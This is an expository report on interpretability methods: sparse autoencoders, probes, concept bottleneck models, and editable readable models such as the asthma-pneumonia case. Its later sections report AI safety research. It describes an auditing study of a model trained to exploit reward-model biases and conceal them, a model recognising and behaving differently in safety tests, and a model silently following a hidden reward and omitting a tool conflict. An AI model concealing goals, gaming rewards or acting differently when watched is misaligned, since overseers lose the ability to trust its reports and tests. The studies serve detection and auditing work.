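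One objection is that a random network preserves much of its input. If the word "boat" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, later layers transform that list in a consistent way, and an SAE can find a latent that is correctly labeled "boat". When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random list, the label scores fell nearly to chance. The high scores therefore came from real structure in the text rather than from anything the model had learned.

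Latents from trained and random models also differed in ways the label scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In random models, latents mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Label scores separated the two in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as models grew. Most of their results use fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable, but detection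 gave similar results. A high average label score is therefore little evidence that training produced the concepts, at least in larger language models.

### Switching off one latent

In tests of behaviour, the dictionary can also exaggerate the effect of a change. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest values, and three latents have values of 2.0, 0.90 and 0.88. Researchers switch off a latent in the layer before, and the values become 2.0, 0.87 and 0.89. The lower two have changed by only 0.03 and 0.01, but they have swapped places, so one latent's activity drops from 0.90 to zero and the other's rises from zero to 0.89.

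An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection and misses both jumps. Li measures the resulting error as

‖predicted change − true change‖ / ‖true change‖

where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1. In the example, the graph would score about 0.98.

Such swaps are common. Across five pairs of public TopK SAEs, switching off one latent changed the selection at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for an average of 73–84% of the total squared change. Repeating the selection, the correction described earlier, cut the median error on one pair from 0.739 to 0.121 but made the predictions of the model's output worse.

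Much of the problem comes from the SAE's selection rule. When latents switched on or off, the change they represented was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation. In two ReLU SAEs, which do not fix the number of active latents, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, and the ordinary graph's median error was 0.075.

Smaller interventions also cause fewer swaps. Reducing a latent by a tenth changed the selection in only 19–25% of cases, and the ordinary graph's median error for these reductions was at most 0.02 on the public TopK pairs. A graph can therefore predict the effect of a small change to a latent accurately and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing it. Anyone who needs the effect of a single removal can rerun the model, which Li found was often faster than computing the improved prediction.

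### When a change has no effect

Suppose a lender lowers an applicant's utilisation from 90% to 30% and the predicted risk stays the same. The model may not use utilisation for this applicant, or another column may be enough to keep the risk high. The new combination of values may also be so unusual that the prediction means little. The lender can investigate by changing other columns and trying more realistic combinations. The lender knows exactly which input was changed, regardless of what utilisation indicates about the applicant's life.

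If researchers switch off a latent labelled "Russian speaker" and the model still replies in Russian, the model may not use that latent here, another latent may have the same effect, or the altered activation may be unlike any the model normally produces. These problems affect explanations based on named input variables as well as those based on discovered concepts, as do interactions and the choice of baseline.

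But the label may also be wrong, or absorption may have moved this kind of user to a different latent. Part of the concept may be in the reconstruction error, which the researchers left in place. The latent may even be a by-product of the dictionary that the model never used as a unit. These possibilities arise only because researchers had to find and name the units. For columns, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model more often. Doing that here would give a more precise measure of the effect of switching off the latent, but it wouldn't show whether "Russian speaker" was the right name for it.

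## When is it enough to name the concepts in advance?

Researchers who already suspect that a model keeps track of the user's first language don't need to discover that concept. They can collect prompts from native speakers of Russian and English, record the model's activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

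where x is the activation, and training on the labelled prompts sets the direction w and the offset b. People choose the probe's name before training it, as they do with a column. The name can still be wrong. If most of the Russian speakers' prompts mention vodka, the probe may learn to detect vodka.

### Known and unknown concepts

In their position paper on SAEs, Peng and colleagues argue that studies of SAEs reach such different conclusions because SAEs usually do worse than simpler methods when someone has already specified the concept, and are most useful when finding the concept is the task. A concept is unknown in this sense if the researcher doesn't know that it is relevant. For example, a researcher may understand surprise perfectly well without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

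The argument about known concepts starts from the reconstruction error. An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation alone, so the reconstruction can't contain anything about a concept that the activation lacks, and it has usually lost something. In the notation of information theory,

I(c; x̂) ≤ I(c; x)

where c is whether the concept is present, x̂ is the reconstruction, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The same holds for the latents.

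The inequality concerns the best possible classifier, so it doesn't settle which probe works better in practice when trained on 50 examples. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so many directions will separate 50 examples perfectly, and most of them rely partly on coincidences. A probe limited to a few latents can fit fewer coincidences. Latents can also help with patterns that a linear probe can't capture. If a concept is present at both ends of a direction but not in the middle, no single cut-off separates it, but two latents, one for each end, can.

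### Probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression. They compared these with probes that used the activations directly.

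For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly. They then cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no average advantage in any of these conditions.

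They did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text too. One latent, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, and it wasn't active on the French phrase. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Searching by label can also miss a good latent. The best one for recognising places in Italy, with an AUC of 0.989, was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

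The result of such a comparison depends on how much work goes into the competing method. SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied one safety task, recognising harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap. Because of these findings and negative results from other groups, the team gave basic SAE research lower priority in March 2025, though it kept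 using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this wasn't a fair test of SAEs, because even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier that depends on only a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. Nanda, the team's head, replied that a clear gap still suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, perhaps because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Another result from the project supports Nanda. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions, without limiting the probes to a few latents, and they too did significantly worse on new jailbreaks. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent, as the inequality allows.

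Later in 2025, the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the team's new approach, advises researchers to start with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and to design new ones only if those fail.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

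*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering, which means getting a model to include a concept in its answers. The concepts were taken 500 at a time from the published labels of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote most of the 144 training examples for each concept. One of the simplest methods uses the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, much like the directions that Makelov and colleagues computed for names. Detection takes the dot product of this difference with a new activation, and steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so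 it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the latent, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. But the difference in means, which anyone with those examples can compute, works slightly better and doesn't require an SAE.

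Better detection didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction can reliably detect a concept without giving much control over the output. Prompting has an advantage in steering because developers train these models to follow instructions.

SAEs did better in a later study. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag with latents active on posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting.

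The comparison favours the SAEs somewhat. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that latents matched best, while someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept has to use whatever the dictionary contains. The LoRA score also came from the original list of concepts, and the new topics were probably easier, since prompting did better on them too. But on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears, the latents did nearly as well as prompting. This suggests that poor labels had hidden how well some latents can steer.

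### Finding what predicts an outcome

Peng and colleagues' main example of an unknown concept is hypothesis generation, which Movva and colleagues studied in 2025. Suppose a publisher has thousands of headlines with the number of clicks each received and wants to know what attracts readers. The researchers first train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines. They then select the latents that best predict the clicks, and a language model labels only those. A common way to select them is LASSO, which chooses weights β to minimise

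ℓ(y, Zβ) + λ Σ |βₘ|

where Z holds the activity of every latent on every text, y is the outcome, and ℓ is the prediction error. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of latents.

Latents for headlines included protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions. For speeches in the US Congress, they included tax cuts for the wealthy and complaints that Congress was doing nothing. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

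An unreliable latent does less harm here than in detection. A latent that is active on only 60% of headlines about protests would miss the other 40% as a detector, but it may still suggest the hypothesis that protests attract clicks. Someone can then mark every headline for whether it mentions a protest and test the hypothesis without the latent.

A correctly labeled concept can mislead even when it correlates strongly with the outcome. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) cites a study in which talk of national parks predicted a speaker's party only because some states have much more public land. Suppose politicians of both parties mention parks in 20% of speeches from western states and 2% of speeches from elsewhere. If 80% of one party's speeches and 20% of the other's come from the west, parks will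 appear in 16.4% of the first party's speeches and 5.6% of the second's. LASSO may then select the latent for parks, even though both parties mention parks equally often within each region.

To prevent this, Xu and colleagues let researchers name variables such as region or topic, and subtract each group's averages before running LASSO:

z̃ = z − z̄(group), ỹ = y − ȳ(group)

In the example, the link between parks and party then disappears. The researchers also give rare groups more weight. They tested their method on summaries of bills in which they had planted known differences. When the relevant topics were rarest, it had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for plain LASSO, where 1 would mean finding every difference without false alarms. If a difference reverses between groups, subtracting averages can cancel it, so the researchers instead have to let each latent's weight vary by group.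 Experts also rated the hypotheses from these methods as more useful on real speeches and classroom transcripts. The search for unknown concepts in text thus worked better when people had first named some of the variables that might distort it.

Discovery also misses many concepts. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on an image model without labels, then checked whether its latents matched the object classes people had marked in a separate set of photographs. A standard ReLU SAE had a reasonably good latent for 26% of the classes, while principal component analysis had one for 8%. A biologist could find useful traits this way, but would probably miss many others.

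Simple methods can sometimes discover unknown concepts too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that an SAE latent for full stops was good at distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, because of a flaw in the dataset. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation, so it would have led them to the same flaw. An SAE's advantage is that it divides what a classifier relies on into several parts, while a probe gives only one direction.

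### Adding a layer of named variables

A concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether a model's output depends on a concept that people have chosen. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect pictures of stripes and a set of other pictures, then train a linear classifier on the activations. Its direction, v, is the vector for stripes. For each zebra picture they calculate

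S = ∇h(x) · v

where h(x) is the model's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation x. If S is positive, adding slightly more of the stripes direction would raise the score. The summary figure is the share of zebra pictures with a positive S. A share of 0.9 means that the effect is usually positive, but it may be tiny.

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, has the named concepts built in:

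ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, might take a knee X-ray as its input x and score it for bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor can correct a score and see how the prediction changes. Shapley values work on f just as they do on a credit model, because the inputs to f are named variables, but they don't explain why g gave the X-ray a particular score for bone spurs.

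These methods differ in how much labelling they need and in what happens if someone leaves out an important concept:

| Method | What people must label | If an important concept isn't on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Examples with and without the concept | Nobody looks for it |
| Concept activation vector | A set of examples of the concept, plus others for contrast | The test covers only the listed concepts |
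| Concept bottleneck model | Every concept on the training inputs, in the original design | The model loses accuracy or hides the concept in another score |
| SAE | Nothing before training, but latents need labels afterwards | It may have a latent |

A bottleneck model of the original kind needs 200,000 concept labels for 10,000 X-rays and 20 concepts. The hidden concept in the table can arise when developers train both parts together. Suppose the list for the knee model omits fractures. Training could make the bone-spur score 0.9 for knees with spurs alone and 0.7 for knees with spurs and a fracture, so that f can distinguish them. The prediction would improve, but "bone spurs" would no longer describe the score accurately.

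Peng and colleagues note that in some newer bottleneck models, a language model proposes the list of concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead takes its candidate concepts from an SAE's dictionary and discards any latent whose direction is too similar to one it has already selected. Using the SAE reduces the risk that people overlook a concept, but the SAE may lack latents for some concepts, and the labels for its latents are uncertain.

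Marks describes a situation that the division into known and unknown concepts doesn't cover well, in which people know the concept but have no data that isolate it. In one experiment, a classifier learned to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier obviously might rely on gender, but these labels can't separate gender from profession, so they can't be used to train a probe for gender alone. Marks and colleagues inspected the latents that the classifier relied on, judged which ones related to gender rather than profession, and switched those off. Marks knows of only one other kind of method that could work under these conditions, concept bottleneck models. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

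### Unnamed variables inside a model for tables

Named inputs don't guarantee named concepts inside a model. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained on a very large number of artificial tables. Given a new table with known outcomes for some rows, it can predict the rest without further training. The columns have names, and one can divide each prediction among them as usual. But the 24 layers of activations between the columns and the prediction have no labels.

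In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) looked for concepts in these layers. They gave TabPFN 64 columns of emergency department data, including vital signs and existing illnesses, to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. Their concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, for example "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock".

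For each neuron and code, they calculated two numbers. Saliency is how much the neuron's activity reveals about whether the patient has the code, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is that code's share of the neuron's total saliency:

selectivity = saliency for this code / sum of saliencies for all codes

If a neuron's saliency is 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other codes, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.6. Knauer and colleagues then shuffled the patients' codes many times to see how often such values arose by chance. Fewer than 1% of the 4,608 neurons they examined, or at most about 46, were significantly salient and selective.

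Some of these neurons represented narrower or broader concepts than the columns. The table had a single column for fluid and electrolyte disorders, but one neuron in the first layer responded much more to a code for electrolyte and acid-base problems than to the code for dehydration. A neuron near the end of the network responded to circulatory diseases in general, which the table recorded in several columns, including irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure. Attributions to the columns wouldn't show that the model had learned either concept.

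TabPFN may represent many concepts even though only a small share of its neurons are selective. Knauer and colleagues could find only concepts on their list of codes, and a concept spread over many neurons would probably fail their test. Selectivity also depends on the list, since adding codes can only lower it. Because the researchers measured associations without changing any neurons, they don't know whether the circulatory neuron affects the predictions.

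## What does it take to reach a finding that someone can act on?

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk came from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers noticed the asthma problem before any hospital relied on the predictions, and correcting it took one edit. Correcting the problem behind Claude's Russian reply took more work, and much of the extra work came before anyone had a name for the problem.

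### Asthma and pneumonia

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that they had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each column a weight. A less accurate system learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

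In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, Caruana recalls that the team asked doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had probably admitted most patients with asthma immediately, possibly to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that produced it.

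Later accounts express different degrees of certainty about this. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, while Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, write only that researchers suspect earlier care was the reason. Admission records could settle the question, but the doctors didn't need the answer before acting. They already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and that was enough reason not to let a model treat it as protective.

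The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma column. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression, in which anyone can look at a column's weight and change it. The neural networks had the same named columns, but the team also needed to see what the model did with each one.

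### Editing one term

For their 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible kind of readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its formula is

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the predicted probability of death and g converts it into log-odds. Each f is a graph that shows how one column, or one pair of columns, changes the prediction. The model had 56 of these terms, one for each of 46 columns and ten for pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. On these data, at least, the researchers gave up no accuracy for a model they could read.

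The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to log-odds of −2, and asthma contributes −0.4. These are the effects of two possible edits:

| Asthma term | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.4) | −2.4 | 8% |
| Deleted (0) | −2.0 | 12% |
| Redrawn by a doctor (+0.4) | −1.6 | 17% |

Deleting the asthma term still understates the risk, because the model then ignores asthma. Redrawing it gets the direction right, but nobody can estimate the size of the effect from these data if most of the patients with asthma received intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another remedy, adding a column strongly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. If the new column accounts for the extra care, the asthma term will probably come out positive without anyone redrawing it.

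A correct edit can lower the model's accuracy on the test set. The patients in that set received the same care as those in the training set, so a model that treats asthma as dangerous will probably predict their deaths less accurately. A hospital that judged the edit by accuracy alone might undo it.

Like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care was again the reason. They proposed to investigate before editing either term. Until then, a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease might still get too low a risk score, even after someone corrected the asthma term.

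Wang and colleagues built a tool that lets doctors redraw such graphs. A physician on their team used it on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built from the records of 26,564 children. Its graph of risk by body temperature had a peak at about 96°F, which had no physiological explanation, and a dip between 103 and 104°F. The physician thought the dip might come from doctors waiting to see whether medicine lowered a fever before treating the child for sepsis. A child with a temperature in that range could have missed needed care, so the physician flattened the dip.

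Experts can also smooth away a pattern that is surprising but true. The tool therefore shows how an edit affects accuracy for different groups of patients, and how the affected patients differ from the rest in other columns. It records every edit, lets users undo edits, and requires them to confirm all edits before saving the model.

The name of a model's output can mislead as much as the name of a column. The sepsis model learned to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, but Wang and colleagues at one point describe its score as the risk of dying from sepsis. A child who died of undiagnosed sepsis would count as low-risk in the training data.

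### From a reply in Russian to the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a visible fault that nobody could explain: Claude sometimes switched languages. They got the idea that Claude had taken one user for a native Russian speaker from their NLA, a pair of models that turns an activation into text and back. In four other transcripts, where Claude switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the NLA's descriptions also repeatedly mentioned the right language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it.

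This persistence made the researchers suspect the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but mistakenly left the replies in the original language, training would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight traces in the English. They later found training examples that matched this description.

The NLA's main contribution was the hypothesis. Once someone suspects the data, ordinary language-detection software can find English prompts with Russian replies without access to activations. It would also find legitimate examples, such as translation requests, so a person or another model would have to sort the results. Finding the faulty pairs doesn't show how many of the switches they caused. The most direct test would be to train the model without them and see whether the switches stop.

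The two investigations compare as follows:

| Step | Pneumonia model | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of a problem | A learned rule that contradicted medical knowledge | Replies in the wrong language |
| Unit of explanation | The asthma column | A phrase in the NLA's text about the user's first language |
| Proposed cause | Patients with asthma received more care | Translated prompts had untranslated replies |
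| Corroboration | Doctors' knowledge of asthma and of hospital practice | The champagne test, five transcripts and matching training data |
| Expertise | Clinicians and someone who could edit the model | People who could judge NLA text and who knew the training data |
| Possible change | Delete or redraw the term | Remove or correct the examples |

The doctors could answer quickly because they were already experts on asthma. No profession has comparable experience with what Claude's activations should contain, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to rely more on experiments and records.

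Sometimes the researchers also needed a second method of looking inside the model. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account, because latents for numbers ending in 91 outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92.

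The text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. This affects what a developer should do, since a model that relies too much on its own arithmetic needs different training from one that sets out to mislead.

The researchers tested another hypothesis by editing the NLA's text. Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. Unlike the edit that put "mouse" into the poem, this one didn't name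 the output it produced. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### An audit with a planted motive

Successful case studies can't show how often a method leads to the right answer. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model whose hidden behavior they already knew. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. The biases included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this.

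The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. The agent could question the target model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the target had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just notice chocolate in every recipe. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand.

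The figures in the table come from Anthropic, and the other results from the paper:

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time | Won 12–15% of the time |
| Pretraining text only | Did well by searching | No benefit |
| Text from all stages of training | Did worse than with pretraining text only | Won more often |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. SAEs didn't reliably help in any of the three conditions.

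A single investigation has a low success rate of 12–15%, but an auditor can run several. If runs are independent, at least one of ten would find the cause 72–80% of the time, compared with at most 26% without an NLA. The auditor would then have to decide which of the ten reports to believe, which is hard when most of them are wrong.

Searching the right documents worked better than interpretability. When only the pretraining text was available, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately. When they could also search data from later training, they mostly looked there, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to start at that stage. An NLA is therefore most valuable when nobody has the relevant data or knows where to look. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found, but it helped them connect a behaviour to its cause.

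Some of the conditions favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also built the NLA from copies of the target model, which had already been trained on the fake documents. This is realistic for a developer auditing its own model, but it means that the NLA contained information about the secret from the start. Finally, they changed an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that provide such evidence.

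### Tests that a model recognises

A model may behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use if it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Nanda describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour, but the model was recognising the tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again.

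The researchers named the concept in advance and found a direction for it using only simple contrasting prompts. Nanda considers this some of the most useful work in interpretability, and points out that attempts to reverse-engineer the whole model contributed nothing to it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't put into words. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the NLA description for any of them indicated awareness of a test. According to Anthropic, this flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

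These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss real cases. On a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, Claude wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged, because the suspicion took up only a small part of a very long response.

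Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested. A developer could use it to choose between two versions of a test. The researchers had Claude rewrite eleven tests to be more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

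### What each stage costs

Estimates of the work needed to explain a model rarely include collecting the named variables, because an institution does that long before anyone asks for an explanation. The pneumonia table has about 650,000 entries, 46 for each of its 14,199 patients. To fill it in, staff had to take medical histories, examine patients, run laboratory tests and read X-rays. Hospitals would have needed most of this information anyway, but a comparison that leaves out the work of collecting it makes explanations based on named variables seem almost effortless.

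Someone also has to document what the entries mean. The recorded heart rate is 0 for 91% of the pneumonia patients, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Zero meant that staff hadn't measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. A reader who didn't know this would mistake the zeros for actual measurements.

Discovering concepts involves storing activations and training a second model on them. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a one-layer model. Each contains 512 numbers, so at two bytes per number they would take up about 8 terabytes. The same number of activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B would take up about 57 terabytes. Researchers can discard activations and run the model again when they need them, but this takes more computation.

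Training an NLA takes a lot of computing even for a medium-sized model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,700, not including the warm start. They warn that the whole process may be too expensive for the largest models.

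The cost of labelling depends on how many latents someone needs. Parkhamchuk and Payne spent $0.39–1.70 per latent on an AI agent that investigated each one. At those prices, labelling the 55 nodes in one of Ameisen and colleagues' pruned graphs would cost $21–94, and labelling all 12 million live latents in the large Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost roughly $5–20 million. It therefore makes sense to save such investigations for latents that matter to a particular question.

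| Stage | Named variables | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the units | 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, plus documentation | Training a dictionary, or 576 chip-hours for the main training of one NLA |
| Computing | Fitting a readable model, or calculating Shapley values | Running the language model and the dictionary, or writing about 500 tokens of NLA text per activation |
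| Labelling | Names exist, but someone may need to check the coding | $0.39–1.70 per latent with an agent |
| Reading | 56 graphs for the pneumonia model | Up to 100,000 active latents for a 2,000-token response |
| Corroborating | Expert knowledge, records and changed inputs | Changed prompts and activations, a second method, and training data |
| Repeating for a new model | The same columns, with new attributions | Usually a new dictionary and new labels |

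The hospital has to collect the values for its columns again for every patient, while a trained dictionary can be applied to any number of new prompts with little more computation than running the model. But the dictionary is harder to reuse when the model changes. A lender that replaces its scoring model can keep the column "utilisation", but latent 3450 in a new dictionary will generally have nothing to do with Arabic script. NLAs may need less repeated work, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transferred well between versions of a model with different final training, though the team didn't study this carefully.

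### Reading a long response

Suppose a response has 2,000 tokens and an SAE has 50 active latents on each. That makes

2,000 × 50 = 100,000

activations of latents to read. At five seconds each, this would take about 139 hours. In practice, many would be repeats, and many others would concern grammar or punctuation, but someone still has to decide which ones to ignore.

A turn-averaged SAE like that of Der and colleagues would have only 50 active latents for the whole response, which someone could read in about four minutes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports two tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In one, the judge had to pick which of ten random turns a set of latents came from. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal particular words or phrases. In the other, the judge chose the turn-averaged set over the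 ordinary set as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time.

The second result shows that the judge considered the shorter list a better summary, not that the latents are correct, and a judge may simply prefer general descriptions. The advantage persisted on turns 150 times longer than the average training turn. An investigator could use the turn-averaged latents to find suspicious responses, then use ordinary latents to find the words involved.

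An NLA would be much slower on the same response, because it would write about 500 tokens to describe each of the 2,000 tokens, or about a million in total. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose sections or take samples. As the blackmail test showed, a sample can miss the important passage.

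### Giving the work to agents

AI agents can now do much of this reading. They can search, group and summarise NLA descriptions as they would any other text, and in the audit of the planted motive an agent did the whole investigation. This saves people time, but they still need to check the reports, particularly when most are wrong.

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their labelling agent tools for testing its own hypotheses. The agent could write texts that should or shouldn't activate a latent, and strengthen the latent to see how the model's output changed. These tests corrected some labels. For example, the standard software had attributed one latent's activity to the word "on", but the latent responded to nouns related to television. Across 27 latents, however, the agent's labels scored 81.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for the standard software's labels.

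The agent also spent effort on the wrong things. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points, without investigating the latent any further. Careful human labels also scored badly, so the agent's lower average doesn't prove that its labels were worse. But it does mean that researchers can't yet show that the extra spending produced better labels.

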